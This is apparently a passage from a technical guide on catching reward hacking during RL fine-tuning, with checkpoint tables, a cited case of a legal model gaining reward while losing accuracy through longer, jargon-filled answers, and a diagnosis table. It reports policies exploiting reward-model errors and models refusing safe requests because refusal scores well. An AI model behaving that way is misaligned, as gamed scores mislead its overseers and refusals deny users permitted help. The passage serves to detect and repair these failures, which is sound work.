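| 300 | 0.86 | 1.5% | 70% | 7% |
| 400 | 0.90 | 1.4% | 55% | 12% |

On a chart of key facts against toxicity, with toxicity on the horizontal axis, the checkpoints move left until step 200 and then mostly down. Between steps 200 and 300, the key-facts score falls by 11 points and toxicity by only half a point. In a test of 400 summaries, half a point is two summaries, which could easily be chance. If the team's rule were to stop after two checkpoints in a row that each lost more than three points on key facts, it would stop at step 400 and go back to the checkpoint from step 200.

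Checks should start early in training. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a legal model's accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% to 33% between steps 15 and 45 of a 476-step run, while its reward rose. The logged KL divergence was still below 0.01, so an alarm based on divergence alone probably wouldn't have gone off. By the end of training, the answers were 86 words longer and contained more citations and legal jargon, but accuracy on a larger set had fallen by 43 percentage points.

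The last checkpoint isn't always the best or the most typical. In one Llama run with the probability reward, HarmBench attack success was 0.033 at step 100, 0.013 at step 200 and 0.153 at step 300. Picking the best of several checkpoints also favours lucky results, so the team should test its final choice on prompts it hasn't used before.

Someone also has to read the responses, starting with those that score highest. Reading several high-scoring answers to the same prompt side by side soon reveals a stock phrase or a missing fact. At the 0.54% rate of confident misses in Lee and colleagues' example, a random sample of 200 responses to harmful prompts would contain about one such miss. The team will find more misses by reading responses that the reward model and an independent evaluator score very differently. Two people should label the same sample, because low agreement may mean that a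 rule is unclear.

Different patterns call for different changes:

| Pattern across checkpoints | Likely cause | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| The reward rises but independent toxicity scores don't improve | The policy exploits the reward model's errors | Stop, return to an earlier checkpoint, and retrain or replace the reward model |
| Toxicity falls and key facts disappear | The reward gives no credit for content | Add a content score, and harmless prompts if there are none, as in the repair of TARS |
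| Refusals of safe requests increase | Refusing is the easiest way to a high score | Add safe prompts that sound dangerous, and reward good answers to them |
| Independent evaluators disagree | At least one has a blind spot | Have people label the disputed responses before training continues |

Retraining works best with fresh comparisons between the current policy's responses. Gao and colleagues estimate the benefit by assuming that each new reward model restarts the RL curve. If $k$ rounds cover a total distance $d$ in equal steps, the final gold score increases by

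$$\beta_{\text{RL}}\,d\,\log k$$

In the earlier example, one long run to a distance of about 9 gained 0.55 points. Two runs of half that distance, with a new reward model in between, would gain 1.79. Real gains are likely to be smaller because the formula assumes the constants never change. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wolf and colleagues found that retraining slows over-optimisation, but each round adds less than the one before.

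A retrained reward model needs the same offline tests as the original, and so does a hosted judge whenever its provider releases a new version. The team should keep the old test responses and scores for comparison.
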